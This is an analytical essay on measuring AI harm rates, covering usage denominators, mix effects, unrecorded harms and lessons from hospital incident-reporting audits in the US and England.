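Harm per conversation falls in every row, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size. But in the last row the fall is so small that the classifier would put about 73% of its weight on "unclassifiable". The second row matters because nobody outside the companies knows how other chatbots changed. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, Google had not published the share of Gemini users who have such conversations.

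Annual rates also obscure when an improvement happened. If the undesired share stayed at 8% throughout 2026 and no company did anything more, the annual rate would drop from 33% to 8%, a fall of 76%. Someone would probably credit a law that took effect in January, even though monthly figures would show that the improvement came the previous autumn.

The series will be hard to continue. OpenAI cautions that its methods will change and that later measurements may not be comparable. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives no new figure for how many users are in crisis. It reports only relative gains on difficult test cases, such as a 50% improvement in safe responses about suicide and self-harm in long conversations, and omits the starting level. That improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 60% to 90%, which would cut failures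 by three quarters, or from 20% to 30%, which would cut them by an eighth.

### Weaker stand-ins for use

Nobody records how many deepfakes people make, so there is no equivalent of ChatGPT's user figures. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead used stars on GitHub, which programmers give to shared code projects to bookmark them. They added up the stars of eight popular projects and halved each star's value every 24 months, assuming that old tools fall out of use. They then adjusted the deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database for this index and for Google searches. The adjusted series jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, whereas the raw counts did not surge until 2023.

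A star is one click by one programmer. It counts the same whether that person never opens the tool again or makes ten thousand videos with it, and the many people who use commercial apps leave no stars. Fading the stars over time also creates errors. If a project stops attracting new stars but everyone who installed it keeps using it as before, the measured exposure halves in two years and the apparent incident rate doubles.

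The researchers tried half-lives of 6, 12 and 24 months and got the same jump each time, so the jump does not depend on how quickly the stars fade. This does not show that stars track the number of deepfakes, and Abraham and colleagues accept that their results describe reporting in relation to the availability of tools. With that denominator, if news coverage did not fall, a law that halved the number of fake videos per user could look the same as one that did nothing.

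Counting the organisations that have adopted a technology also fails, because use can keep growing after nearly all of them have adopted it. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, the software that handles job applications. That figure can hardly rise, but the number of hiring decisions that AI shapes could double next year without anyone outside those companies noticing.

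Insurers want a general figure for all of AI, something like deaths per mile driven. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to build one from public data. Their usage index averages ChatGPT's weekly users and daily messages, Gemini's monthly users, the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and, with double weight, business spending on access to models. Their incident index averages entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and two sets of company disclosures on matters such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index to 19.3 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

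Several components grow for reasons unrelated to opportunities for harm. Newer "reasoning" models may process many times more tokens to answer the same question. If a model used twenty times as many, harm per token would fall by 95% even if every answer stayed the same. Business spending grew 25-fold in two years, but that does not mean there were 25 times as many opportunities for harm. In the incident count, a banned account may represent a harm that the company prevented, and a company that invests in detection will ban more accounts.

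Trout and colleagues list most of these faults themselves and call the finding directional. They also recalculated the ratio leaving out each series and each pair of series in turn, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. This is a sensible check against a single unusual series, but it can't detect a fault that the series share, such as usage measures that nearly all grow faster than real opportunities for harm. Only one of their comparisons takes both numbers from the same company, OpenAI. Between 2024 and 2025, its moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%.

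Even a perfect version of this index would be little use for judging a safeguard. It combines lawsuits over copyright, abusive images and bad advice from every developer, so one company's improvement would not be noticeable in the average.

### Why attacks and fraud resist a denominator

Drivers don't set out to crash, so miles driven are a fair measure of their chances to crash. For cyberattacks, the equivalent measure is the number of attempts, including those that failed and those that nobody noticed. Attackers don't publish their attempts, and a bank that repels an attack usually has no reason to tell anyone.

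Existing figures can be badly misleading. Mengesha and colleagues looked at breaches of large financial firms in Verizon's annual collection of security incidents. Successful breaches made up 87% of the recorded incidents at these firms in the first year and 96% in the second. These shares are probably so high because firms deal with failed attacks internally and outside investigators hear only about the successes, not because large firms stop almost no attacks. Recorded breaches at large firms also fell from 117 to 50 between the two years while those across the financial sector rose by 40%, probably because different organisations contributed data. The researchers left the question unclassified, which seems right.

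Investment scams that use deepfakes present the same difficulty. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, a rise of about 50%. It first gave AI its own section in the 2025 report, so there is no earlier figure for scams involving AI. Suppose the complaints did track deepfake scams. Each attempt then became about 50% more likely to succeed if the number of attempts stayed the same, but about 25% less likely if the number doubled. Security firms report very large increases in attempts, but their figures cover different kinds of attack over different periods.

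One could divide the number of complaints by the number of American adults who use the internet, about 249 million. That number barely changes from year to year, so the rate rises about as fast as complaints do. Mengesha and colleagues consider this kind of denominator easy but weak, because it includes everyone who could be a target, not only the people scammers approached. One advantage is that scammers can't change it.

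If a bank's new warning screen halves the success rate of scam attempts, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, and scammers respond by sending twice as many messages, just as many people lose their savings. The bank can fairly say that its screen stops scams, because the rate per attempt has fallen. A government that promised to protect the public should use victims per resident, and that rate hasn't improved. The two rates mostly move together when harm is accidental, but they diverge when it is deliberate, because the people causing it adjust to the safeguard.

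### When the mix of use changes

Even an excellent denominator can mislead when it adds together uses that carry different risks. Take a self-driving car company whose vehicles have 1 crash per million miles on highways and 5 per million in cities. In the first year, 20% of its miles are on highways. In the second it expands its long-distance service, and the figure is 70%. The overall rates are:

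first year: (0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × 5) = 4.2 crashes per million miles

second year: (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 5) = 2.2 crashes per million miles

The company can announce that crashes per mile fell by 48%, even though its cars are just as likely to crash on any given road as they were before.

The same effect can hide a real improvement. Suppose another company starts with 70% highway driving and an overall rate of 2.2. It halves its crash rate on both kinds of road, to 0.5 on highways and 2.5 elsewhere. In the same year it expands into cities, so that highways make up only 20% of its miles. Its overall rate falls only to 2.1, so a safeguard that prevented half of all crashes would appear to have almost no effect.

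Chatbot incident rates are open to the same error. Suppose general assistants respond badly in 10% of conversations about self-harm, and companion chatbots, which play a friend or romantic partner, in 40%. If companions' share of these conversations falls from half to a fifth, the overall rate drops from 25% to 16% without any product improving. A similar shift may have happened. Character.AI, the largest companion platform, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025, while the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot each week grew about sevenfold over the two years. The self-harm estimate would miss such a shift because it applies the same rate to every chatbot.

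The remedy is to stratify, which means calculating a separate rate for each kind of use. The first car company would report rates of 1 and 5 in both years, showing that neither had changed. This requires splitting the incidents and the exposure in the same way. If the company publishes only its total mileage, readers can't calculate a crash rate for cities, even if they know that 12 crashes happened there.

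Anyone who needs a single number can standardise the rate by applying the same mix of highway and city miles to both years. With the first year's mix, which was 20% highway miles, the first company's rate is 4.2 in both years. The mix should be chosen in advance, because it can determine whether the standardised rate rises or falls when the rates for different uses move in opposite directions. Suppose highway crashes fall from 1 to 0.5 per million miles and city crashes rise from 5 to 5.5. The standardised rate rises from 4.2 to 4.5 with 20% highway miles, but falls from 1.4 to 1.0 with 90%. Reports should include the separate rates alongside the standardised one so that readers can see when this is happening.

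Another way to standardise is to calculate how many incidents the old rates would have produced under the new pattern of use. If the first company drives 10 million miles in its second year, 7 million of them on highways, its old rates predict 22 crashes, 7 on highways and 15 in cities. It actually had 22, so the ratio of actual to expected crashes is 1, meaning no change. This method needs the second year's mileage by type of road but only the total number of crashes, which helps when reports don't record where each crash happened.

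For health care, Santoro wants every denominator broken down by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway, the route a patient takes through treatment. Separating the pathways mainly accounts for differences in how AI is used, because a system that reads routine scans and one that helps in intensive care are used on very different patients. Separating patients by race or insurance status shows whether an improvement reached everyone. If a system becomes safer for the insured majority but more dangerous for uninsured patients, the average may still improve.

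For chatbots, the obvious divisions are the user's age, the type of product and the length of the conversation. Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate analyses of teenagers and of character platforms, since most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers. Safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on, so OpenAI already tests long conversations separately. But its 0.15% figure covers all users and is not broken down by age or length.

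## Estimating how many harms go unrecorded

Dividing a count by a good measure of exposure gives the rate of recorded incidents. To get the rate of harm, we also need the recording share, the fraction of true harms that get recorded. Hardly anybody has measured it for AI. We can still work out where harms go unrecorded and look at hospitals, where investigators have measured the share twice. We can also calculate how large an error would overturn a conclusion.

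### From a harm to a database entry

Suppose a government agency uses AI to assess disability claims, and the system wrongly refuses 1,000 people in a year. Each refusal must pass through six stages before it appears in a public database. The pass rates below are invented, and each applies only to the refusals that passed the previous stage.

| Stage | What must happen | Pass rate | Harms left |
|---|---|---|---|
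| Detection | Somebody notices that the refusal was wrong | 50% | 500 |
| Attribution | Somebody finds out that AI was involved | 40% | 200 |
| Recording | A complaint or internal report puts it in writing | 50% | 100 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a journalist, court or regulator | 20% | 20 |
| Capture | The database's contributors or software find it | 50% | 10 |
| Scope | It fits the database's definition | 80% | 8 |

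Each stage lets through at least a fifth of the harms that reach it, but only 0.8% of all the harms reach the database. A refusal has to pass only the first three stages to enter the agency's own complaints file, so that file would hold 100 refusals, a recording share of 10%.

Because the rates are multiplied together, small changes in several of them compound. If a newspaper campaign raised four of the six rates by a fifth each, the database would receive about 17 entries instead of 8, and the system would seem to have become twice as harmful.

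### Which harms get through

Sudden, visible harms are the most likely to be recorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore that mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. Armed police handcuffed the student. The AI's role was obvious, and journalists were almost certain to report the incident.

A child who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot is much less likely to appear in a database. The parents may blame adolescence for the child's withdrawal, or suspect the chatbot but not want to tell a reporter. Other harms are spread so thinly that no victim can detect them. If a CV filter slightly lowers the scores of older applicants, each rejected person sees only their own rejection. Mengesha and colleagues write that databases built from news over-represent sudden, dramatic events covered in English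 and include too few slow or widely spread harms.

The choice of database also affects how many incidents are found. Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Somebody who searched only the AIID could have missed most of them. The researchers removed duplicates, so an incident that appeared in two databases counts for only one, which makes the split an imperfect measure of each database's coverage.

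Overlap between two databases can sometimes be used to estimate how many incidents both have missed. Suppose one contains 100 incidents, another contains 80, and 40 appear in both. The first contains half of the second's incidents, which suggests it contains about half of all incidents, so the total would be about 200. This works only if the two databases collect incidents independently. AI incident databases mostly draw on the same news, so a story prominent enough for one will probably be in the other. That inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

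### Two audits of hospital files

The best evidence on what share of harms gets recorded comes from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). It has twice identified harms to patients and then checked whether the hospitals had recorded them.

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012) compared harms found in medical records with those recorded in hospitals' incident reporting systems. It used a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65. Nurses searched the medical records for clues such as a fall or an abnormal test result. Physicians then read the suspicious records in full and decided whether medical care had harmed the patient. They found 302 harm events, a term that includes unavoidable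 side effects as well as mistakes. When asked whether each event was in an incident reporting system, hospitals answered for 293 and had recorded 40 of those, or 14%.

Staff were not much more likely to report severe harms, and had reported 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. The type of event made much more difference. Staff had reported every fall but only 1 of 17 catheter-related events. A fall happens at a particular moment, often in front of somebody, whereas an infection develops over days.

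HHS OIG repeated the exercise with 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. Reviewers found 299 harm events, and hospitals answered questions about 266 of them in 2023. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had missed 49% of these 266 events, and that investigators could not tell whether hospitals had captured another 16%. That leaves 94 events, or 35%, that hospitals had definitely captured. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in 2025, says hospitals often missed events because they defined harm narrowly.

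In the earlier study, administrators thought that their staff had probably not seen most of the unreported events as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious error or because the harm was a known side effect. But a quarter of all events were of a kind that staff usually did report. Administrators suspected that staff had not reported these because they were short of time or assumed that a colleague would do it.

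The reasons given later for missing events were similar. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* reports that staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying disease. About a sixth were of a kind that the hospital did not normally record. Staff said that their systems should have caught only 8% of the missed events.

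Most of these reasons have close parallels in AI. A reviewer who reads a long, intense conversation between a lonely user and a chatbot may regard it as normal use. If the user's depression later gets worse, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot contributed or the depression would have worsened anyway.

A legal duty to report did not ensure that hospitals reported harm either. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) tracked the 94 captured events. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them to outside authorities, but hospitals reported only 5. They voluntarily reported another 7 to outside bodies. These figures exclude confidential reports to patient safety organisations. Some hospitals had wrongly concluded that an infection did not meet the reporting criteria. AI companies will have at least as much room for such mistakes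 when they decide whether their system probably caused a serious incident.

### What the hospital figures do to a trend

HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) compares the underlying rates of harm. Harm affected 27% of patients in the 2008 sample and 25% in the 2018 sample, a difference that was not statistically significant. The samples were too small to detect a modest change, the reviewers had updated some of their definitions, and Medicare patients had more chronic illness by 2018. Still, the rate of harm seems to have stayed roughly the same.

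The share of harms that hospitals recorded changed between 2008 and 2018. If it rose from 14% to 35%, the number of recorded harms would have grown to 2.5 times its 2008 level with no change in the true rate of harm. If hospitals had also captured all of the unclear events, the 2018 share would have been 51%, and the number would have grown to about 3.6 times its 2008 level. Even if a programme had halved the true rate of harm, recorded harm would have risen by between 25% and about 80%.

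Part of this growth may come from how HHS OIG asked the question. For the 2012 study, it asked about incident reporting systems, while for the later one it also counted "other surveillance systems". Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals most often found the captured events through record reviews (54%) or real-time monitoring of patients (40%). HHS OIG did accept some other documents, such as infection logs, for the 2012 study, and it now describes the 14% as covering both kinds of system, so it isn't clear how much the measure widened. Hospitals also had to look back about five years in the second study and only two in the first, which may explain some of the unclear cases.

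A company could measure its own recording share in the same way. Suppose clinicians review a random sample of its conversations and find 200 harmful ones, 30 of which are in its incident log. The estimated recording share is 15%, plus or minus about five percentage points. If a second audit after the safeguard is introduced finds 50 of 200 harmful conversations in the log, the estimated share has risen to 25%. That is a 1.7-fold increase, but with samples of this size the true increase could be anywhere from about 1.1-fold to 2.5-fold. The company should publish the audit's margin of error along with the corrected rate.

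### News reports against official crash reports

Abraham and colleagues made the most direct check on an AI incident database by comparing the AIID's entries on self-driving cars with the collision reports that companies testing such cars in California must file within ten days. Official reports are imperfect, as the hospital figures show, but they don't depend on a journalist taking an interest.

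The database held 75 incidents over 128 months, from July 2014 to February 2025, and 57% of the months had none. The mean reporting delay was 170 days. The researchers' model of the delays implies that about half of reports arrive within 17 days and about a quarter take more than three months. If someone evaluates a safeguard soon after launch, the latest months will look safer than they will once the late reports arrive.

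Abraham and colleagues sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. They did this separately for the news-based series and the official one, from January 2019 to February 2025. The two series put the month in the same phase 15.3% of the time. If one shuffled the months at random, keeping each series' own mix of phases, they would still agree 9.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that was possible:

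κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.062 is close to worthless. (The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, although its dates span only 74.)

More than half of the disagreement was unavoidable, because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months. Those months went into a phase called "no evidenced occurrence", which never occurred in the official series. In the other 39 months, the phases still matched only about 13 times.

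The researchers also ran a standard algorithm that looks for turning points, the dates when the typical level of a series shifts. It found five in the official reports. The news-based series matched two of these, February 2021 and November 2024, but missed those in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023. The news-based series also had a turning point in October 2022 that the official series lacked.

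This is strong evidence against treating monthly changes in the database as changes in the number of crashes, but weaker evidence about why the two differ. The database covers more than California, and the researchers set aside Teslas and crashes in other states only at a later step, so the two series probably did not cover the same cars. The monthly counts are also very small. If the database consistently captured 8% of crashes, and crashes tripled from 5 in one month to 15 in another, the expected number of entries would rise from 0.4 to 1.2. The month with fewer crashes would still, by chance, have at least as many entries as the other a little over 40% of the time.

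Abraham and colleagues accept that the database alone is not enough to identify the phases, but argue that a panel of experts could still interpret it. To show how such a panel might reason, they excluded Teslas, focused on California, and picked out three events from the news reports: Waymo's first reported incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival as a competitor by June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. They say this approach finds two of the most important turning points in the official data.

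I don't find this very persuasive. The paper describes no panel. The researchers did the reasoning themselves, in a paper that had just compared the database with the official reports, so they knew roughly what they were looking for. Their last two events also come about six months and two months after the nearest official turning points that the algorithm had missed. A better test would give the news reports to experts who had not seen the official data, and record the turning points they chose before comparing them with the official ones.

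The reasoning also assumes that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that changes in the number of crashes mostly reflect changes in how much the cars are driven. That may well be true of self-driving cars in California. But somebody judging a safety practice wants to find out whether the rate of harm changed, and the reasoning assumes an answer to that question. The researchers concede that their method identifies changes in deployment, not in underlying risk, so experts can use news reports to learn that Cruise had entered the market but not whether a new braking system worked.

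### How far the recording share would have to move

Often nobody can measure the recording share, but we can ask how much it would have to change to erase an apparent benefit. This is a tipping-point check. The equation from the start gives:

change in harm rate = change in recorded rate ÷ change in recording share

where each change is the later value divided by the earlier one. The benefit disappears when the two changes on the right are equal. If recorded incidents per conversation fell by 30%, a 30% fall in the recording share would account for all of it.

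| Fall in the recorded rate | A share of 10% would have to fall to | A share of 60% would have to fall to |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 54% |
| 30% | 7% | 42% |
| 50% | 5% | 30% |
| 80% | 2% | 12% |

The relative change is the same in both columns, but a much smaller change in recording produces it when the share is low. A drop from 60% to 42% means a company has stopped recording nearly a fifth of all harms, which somebody would probably notice. A drop from 10% to 7% could happen because one conscientious employee left. In the disability example, that drop would only require disclosure to fall from 20% to 17% and capture from 50% to 41%.

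A safeguard can prevent some harms but too few to be worth its cost. If it must prevent at least 20% of harms to be worthwhile, a 40% fall in the recorded rate is enough only if the share of harms that get recorded fell by no more than a quarter. At exactly a quarter, the actual rate of harm fell by 20% (0.6 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8).

A company cannot record more than 100% of harms, so if it already records 80%, better recording can raise its recorded rate by at most 25%. If the recorded rate rises by 50%, at least some of that increase comes from a rise in the actual rate of harm.

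The hospital figures give a rough idea of how much recording shares tend to move, which we need to know to judge whether a given change is plausible. Growth of 2.5 to 3.6 times over ten years is about 10% to 14% a year, if it was steady, so a 10% change in a recorded rate from one year to the next is very weak evidence that actual harm changed. AI companies and databases are newer than hospital reporting systems and change their methods more often, so I expect their recording shares to move faster.

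The usage index that Trout and colleagues built for insurers shows why the size of the tipping point isn't enough on its own. Their recorded incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%, so the share of harms that got recorded would have had to fall to a fifth of its former level to erase the improvement. That is a large drop, but by their measure use grew about 19-fold. If harm per use had stayed the same, there would have been about 19 times as many harms, and it is doubtful that journalists, courts and moderators would have recorded 19 times as many.

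### Putting bounds on what is missing

When we are uncertain what share of harms gets recorded, we can calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose recorded harms fall from 100 to 60 per million conversations, and we know only that the company recorded between 10% and 50% of harms in each period. The true rate was between 200 and 1,000 per million before the drop and between 120 and 600 after it. Harm could have fallen by 88% (from 1,000 to 120) or tripled (from 200 to 600).

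If we can narrow the share of harms that get recorded to between 40% and 50% in both years, the true rate is 200 to 250 in the first year and 120 to 150 in the second, a fall of between 25% and 52%. We'd get the same range without knowing the share itself if we could show that it didn't rise by more than a quarter or fall by more than a fifth between the two years. Evidence that recording stayed stable is therefore often more useful than a rough estimate of how many harms went unrecorded.

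Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose bounds of this kind for studies that use AI incident databases, following work by the economist Charles Manski. The range widens as the unreported fraction grows. They do not apply the method to real data. They also suggest the E-value, a measure of how strong an unknown outside cause would have to be to explain a result. The outside cause must be linked both to whatever is under study and to the harm. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is:

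E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

A 40% fall is a ratio of 0.6, or 1.67 when inverted, which gives an E-value of about 2.7. To explain the whole fall, an outside cause would need to be associated with both the safeguard and the harm by a factor of at least 2.7 each. The E-value is a reasonable check on rival explanations for a real fall in harm, but not on changes in recording. If the company recorded 1.67 times as large a share of harms before the safeguard as after it, that alone would produce the whole 40% fall. Comparing a possible change in recording with 2.7 instead of 1.67 would make the result seem much more robust than it is.

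The harms on record also set a minimum, which Mengesha and colleagues call a hard lower bound. That bound is only as reliable as the entries, and the AIID accepts alleged harms, some of which will turn out to be false. Yearly lower bounds also do not show whether harms are rising or falling. If there were at least 2 harms in one year and at least 12 in the next, the true numbers could still have fallen from 5,000 to 3,000.

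### When stable biases cancel out

Mengesha and colleagues are right that a stable bias cancels out of a trend, even if 95% of harms go unrecorded. But the bias has to be stable in several ways at once.

For changes in the count to track changes in harm, the overall share of harms that gets recorded has to stay the same, even as harm becomes more or less common. The hospital studies suggest that this share can change severalfold in a decade while harm barely changes. In the 2012 hospital study, one reason administrators gave for events going unreported was that they happen frequently. Similarly, journalists around the world will cover the first chatbot suicide but may not cover the fiftieth. The recorded share can therefore fall as harm grows, so the count can level off while harm keeps rising. If a safeguard makes a harm rare enough to be newsworthy again, the recorded share can rise, which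 hides part of the safeguard's benefit.

Even if the recorded share of each kind of harm stays constant, the bias may not cancel out. Suppose a database records 50% of sudden harms from a chatbot, such as instructions that lead to an injury, and 2% of slow ones, such as growing dependence. Suppose also that a safeguard halves the sudden harms while the slow ones increase.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
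|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden harms (recorded) | 100 (50) | 50 (25) | down 50% |
| Slow harms (recorded) | 900 (18) | 1,100 (22) | up 22% |
| All true harms | 1,000 | 1,150 | up 15% |
| All recorded harms | 68 | 47 | down 31% |

The recorded total falls by nearly a third while actual harm rises, even though the same share of each kind of harm is recorded as before. Reporting each kind of harm separately, as with highway and city miles, fixes this only for the kinds that somebody thought to separate.

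The bias also fails to cancel when a database contains a steady number of entries that aren't real harms, such as safety tests or false allegations. Suppose there are 20 of these every year, and genuine entries fall from 40 to 20. The total falls from 60 to 40, a drop of 33%, although genuine incidents fell by half. Because the extra entries add to the count instead of multiplying it, they don't cancel when we divide one year's total by the other's. They do cancel when we subtract, which gives the correct drop of 20.

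The argument is therefore most believable for one kind of harm over a short period, when the same people use the same form and nothing has drawn unusual attention to the subject. A new safeguard can break those conditions if it comes with closer monitoring.

Assuming that the recorded share of harms stays the same is even less believable when comparing organisations, because two companies have no particular reason to record the same share. Fierce Healthcare reports that teaching hospitals in the 2025 study missed harm events more often than other hospitals did. HHS OIG thought this might be because they provide more complex care. A ranking based on the hospitals' own files would have made the teaching hospitals look safer than they were.

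## What hospitals learned from judging safety by incident reports

English hospitals have sent incident reports to a national database since 2003. Researchers have tested two interpretations of the totals against other evidence, and neither is well supported. The more obvious one is that a hospital with many reports is dangerous. The other, which officials came to prefer, is that such a hospital is open about its mistakes and therefore safer.

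### England's national database

The National Patient Safety Agency, a government body, set up the National Reporting and Learning System to collect reports of any unintended or unexpected event that harmed or could have harmed a patient. Reporting was voluntary at first. Staff entered each report into their hospital's software, and the hospital uploaded it.

*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) counts 66,931 reports for 2003 to 2005 and 1,093,091 for 2013 from acute hospitals, which treat short-term illness and injury. Over the decade, 70% of the reports described events that did no harm, and 0.9% described severe harm or death.

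According to the National Reporting and Learning System's *Quarterly Data Summary* (2009), the median acute trust (an NHS organisation that runs one or more hospitals) filed 18.8 reports per 1,000 admissions in 2005–06 and 48.2 two years later. Among the quarter of trusts that reported least, the median rose from 1.9 to 23.8. The agency that ran the system attributed the growth to better reporting and a changing safety culture rather than to more safety problems. That is surely right, because hospital care cannot have become that much more dangerous in two years.

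It also argued that high reporting tends to be a mark of reliable organisations. Its evidence included the finding that severe harm and death made up only 0.51% of reports at the trusts that reported most, against 1.07% at those that reported least. But the high reporters filed about three times as many reports per admission. Multiplying the medians gives roughly 0.37 reports of severe harm or death per 1,000 admissions at the high reporters and 0.25 at the low reporters. The high reporters' percentage was smaller because they reported more minor events, so it does not show that fewer patients were seriously harmed.

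### Why the regulator used the reports

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects English hospitals and has to decide which to visit first. From April 2010, trusts had to notify it of incidents that caused at least moderate harm, which they did through the national database. CQC used these records in "Intelligent Monitoring", a set of indicators for choosing where to inspect. Howell and colleagues report that CQC also looked at each hospital's reporting rate, and that an inquiry into failings at one English hospital had expressed disbelief that such checks were not already routine.

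CQC's reasoning was sensible, because a signal only a little better than chance can still help an inspector choose between two hospitals, as long as nobody treats it as a verdict. CQC told West Hertfordshire Hospitals that the indicators would raise questions about care and that it would not judge a trust on them alone. After the first 18 inspections, CQC said that hospitals in its highest risk band had tended to deliver poorer care. It added that this was not always so, since its inspection of Nottingham University Hospitals, also in a higher band, had been reassuring.

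That early success did not last. UKRI's *Using big data to detect failing hospitals* describes King's College London research which found that Intelligent Monitoring could not accurately predict inspection results. CQC then redesigned the system. But the risk score combined many indicators, so its failure does not show how good the incident reports were.

In its *Assessment of compliance with the Code of Practice for Official Statistics* (2015), the UK Statistics Authority refused to designate the figures from NHS incident reports as National Statistics, the label for official figures of the highest standard. NHS England, which by then ran the database, did not know how complete or accurate the reports were. The Authority warned of "a risk that inappropriate decisions may be made" from them.

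### What reporting rates go along with

Howell and colleagues studied whether a hospital's reporting rate indicates how safe it is. They used data from 148 acute trusts and left out specialist hospitals because those work so differently. They calculated each trust's reports per 100 admissions for 2011 (the median was 5.87) and compared the rates with other facts about each trust.

The main measure was a mortality index, which divides the number of deaths in hospital or within 30 days of discharge by the number expected given the patients' ages and illnesses. The researchers also used patients' ratings of their care, negligence claims and a national staff survey. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least that strong by chance if there were no real relationship.

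| Compared with the reporting rate | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality index | −0.01 | 0.91 |
| Patients' ratings of care | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Number of beds | −0.07 | 0.43 |
| Nurses per bed | −0.01 | 0.87 |
| Negligence claims per bed | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| Staff say the trust encourages reporting | 0.26 | below 0.01 |
| Staff say they hear about incidents | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Staff say they get feedback on changes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
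| Staff say reports stay confidential | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Staff say the trust punishes those involved | −0.18 | 0.03 |
| Staff reported an incident in the last month | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Staff saw an incident in the last month | 0.09 | 0.29 |

The last two rows are the most informative. Trusts with high reporting rates had more staff who said they had reported an incident, but not clearly more who said they had seen one. We would expect this pattern if the rates mainly reflect willingness to report.

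None of these links is strong. Even the correlation with encouragement accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the trusts' rankings. Because the survey had nine questions about incidents, researchers would customarily use a stricter threshold for statistical significance, which only the link with encouragement would clearly pass.

The study found no link with mortality, but that rules out only a strong relationship, not a weak one. With 148 trusts, the result is consistent with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.17 and 0.15. Mortality is also a poor measure of safety. Howell and colleagues cite research in which the mortality index was only weakly related to the proportion of deaths that better care could have avoided. If the index barely measures safety, even a good measure of safety might not correlate with it.

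An earlier study, *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009), reached much the same result. It followed all English acute hospitals for 18 months in the reporting system's early years. Higher reporting was associated with better answers about safety culture in the staff survey and with better risk-management ratings from the NHS Litigation Authority, which handled negligence claims. It was not associated with mortality, hospital size or length of stay.

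Howell and colleagues say that the earlier researchers blamed low reporting for the lack of a link with outcomes. That explanation is not in the abstract of the 2009 study, but it is reasonable, because rates are noisy when a database holds few reports from each hospital. If low volume were the whole problem, the correlation should have appeared once reports passed a million a year, but it did not.

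### A muddle over negligence claims

The tables in the 2015 study show no statistically significant link between a hospital's overall reporting rate and its negligence claims per bed. The simple correlation has a p-value of 0.12, which rises to 0.49 after adjustment for staffing and other factors. Yet the abstract says that hospitals with more reports had significantly fewer claims, which would be good evidence that hospitals that report more are safer if the tables supported it.

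The only significant result about claims is in the opposite direction. Trusts with more claims per bed had more reports of actual harm (p = 0.01). One sentence in the results section describes this link as negative, but the coefficient is positive and the discussion section describes the link as positive.

Howell and colleagues suggest that staff may be more likely to report a harm when they expect the patient to sue. Another possibility is that reports of harm partly track real harm. Two other results are weak evidence for this: trusts with more doctors per bed had fewer reports of harm, and trusts with higher mortality had slightly more reports of death. However, the 688 reported deaths come to fewer than five per trust, and a study that runs dozens of tests will find a few such links by chance.

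Howell and colleagues conclude that nobody should use overall reporting rates to assess hospital safety, but they also recommend a short national list of tightly defined incidents, as in Hong Kong. Hospitals would then at least be counting the same thing, such as operations on the wrong limb. This recommendation gives some support to people who think better rules could make incident rates informative.

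### The case against measuring with reports

Kaveh Shojania, a Canadian specialist in patient safety, makes the opposing case in PSNet's *In Conversation With…Kaveh G. Shojania, MD* (2011). He argues that reports exist to bring rare and dangerous events to the attention of somebody who can investigate while witnesses still remember them, and that one report is enough for this purpose. He thinks aggregate data from reports are useless, and that hospitals waste money on software that turns them into pie charts.

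The most common incident reports are the least useful, because most hospitals receive more reports of falls than of anything else, and the causes of falls are well known. Shojania would replace those reports with a short checklist for each fall, covering questions such as whether the patient was on sedatives or the room was dark. He would save full investigations for events such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. He estimates that reporting captures about 5% of the events it is meant to catch. Howell and colleagues cite the same figure from a review of case notes at an English hospital, and HHS OIG put the share at 14% in American hospitals in its 2012 report.

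A low reporting rate would matter less if it were stable, but staff can stop reporting a problem because they have grown used to it. When reports of a particular error fall by half, the count alone doesn't show whether the ward fixed the cause or came to see the error as normal.

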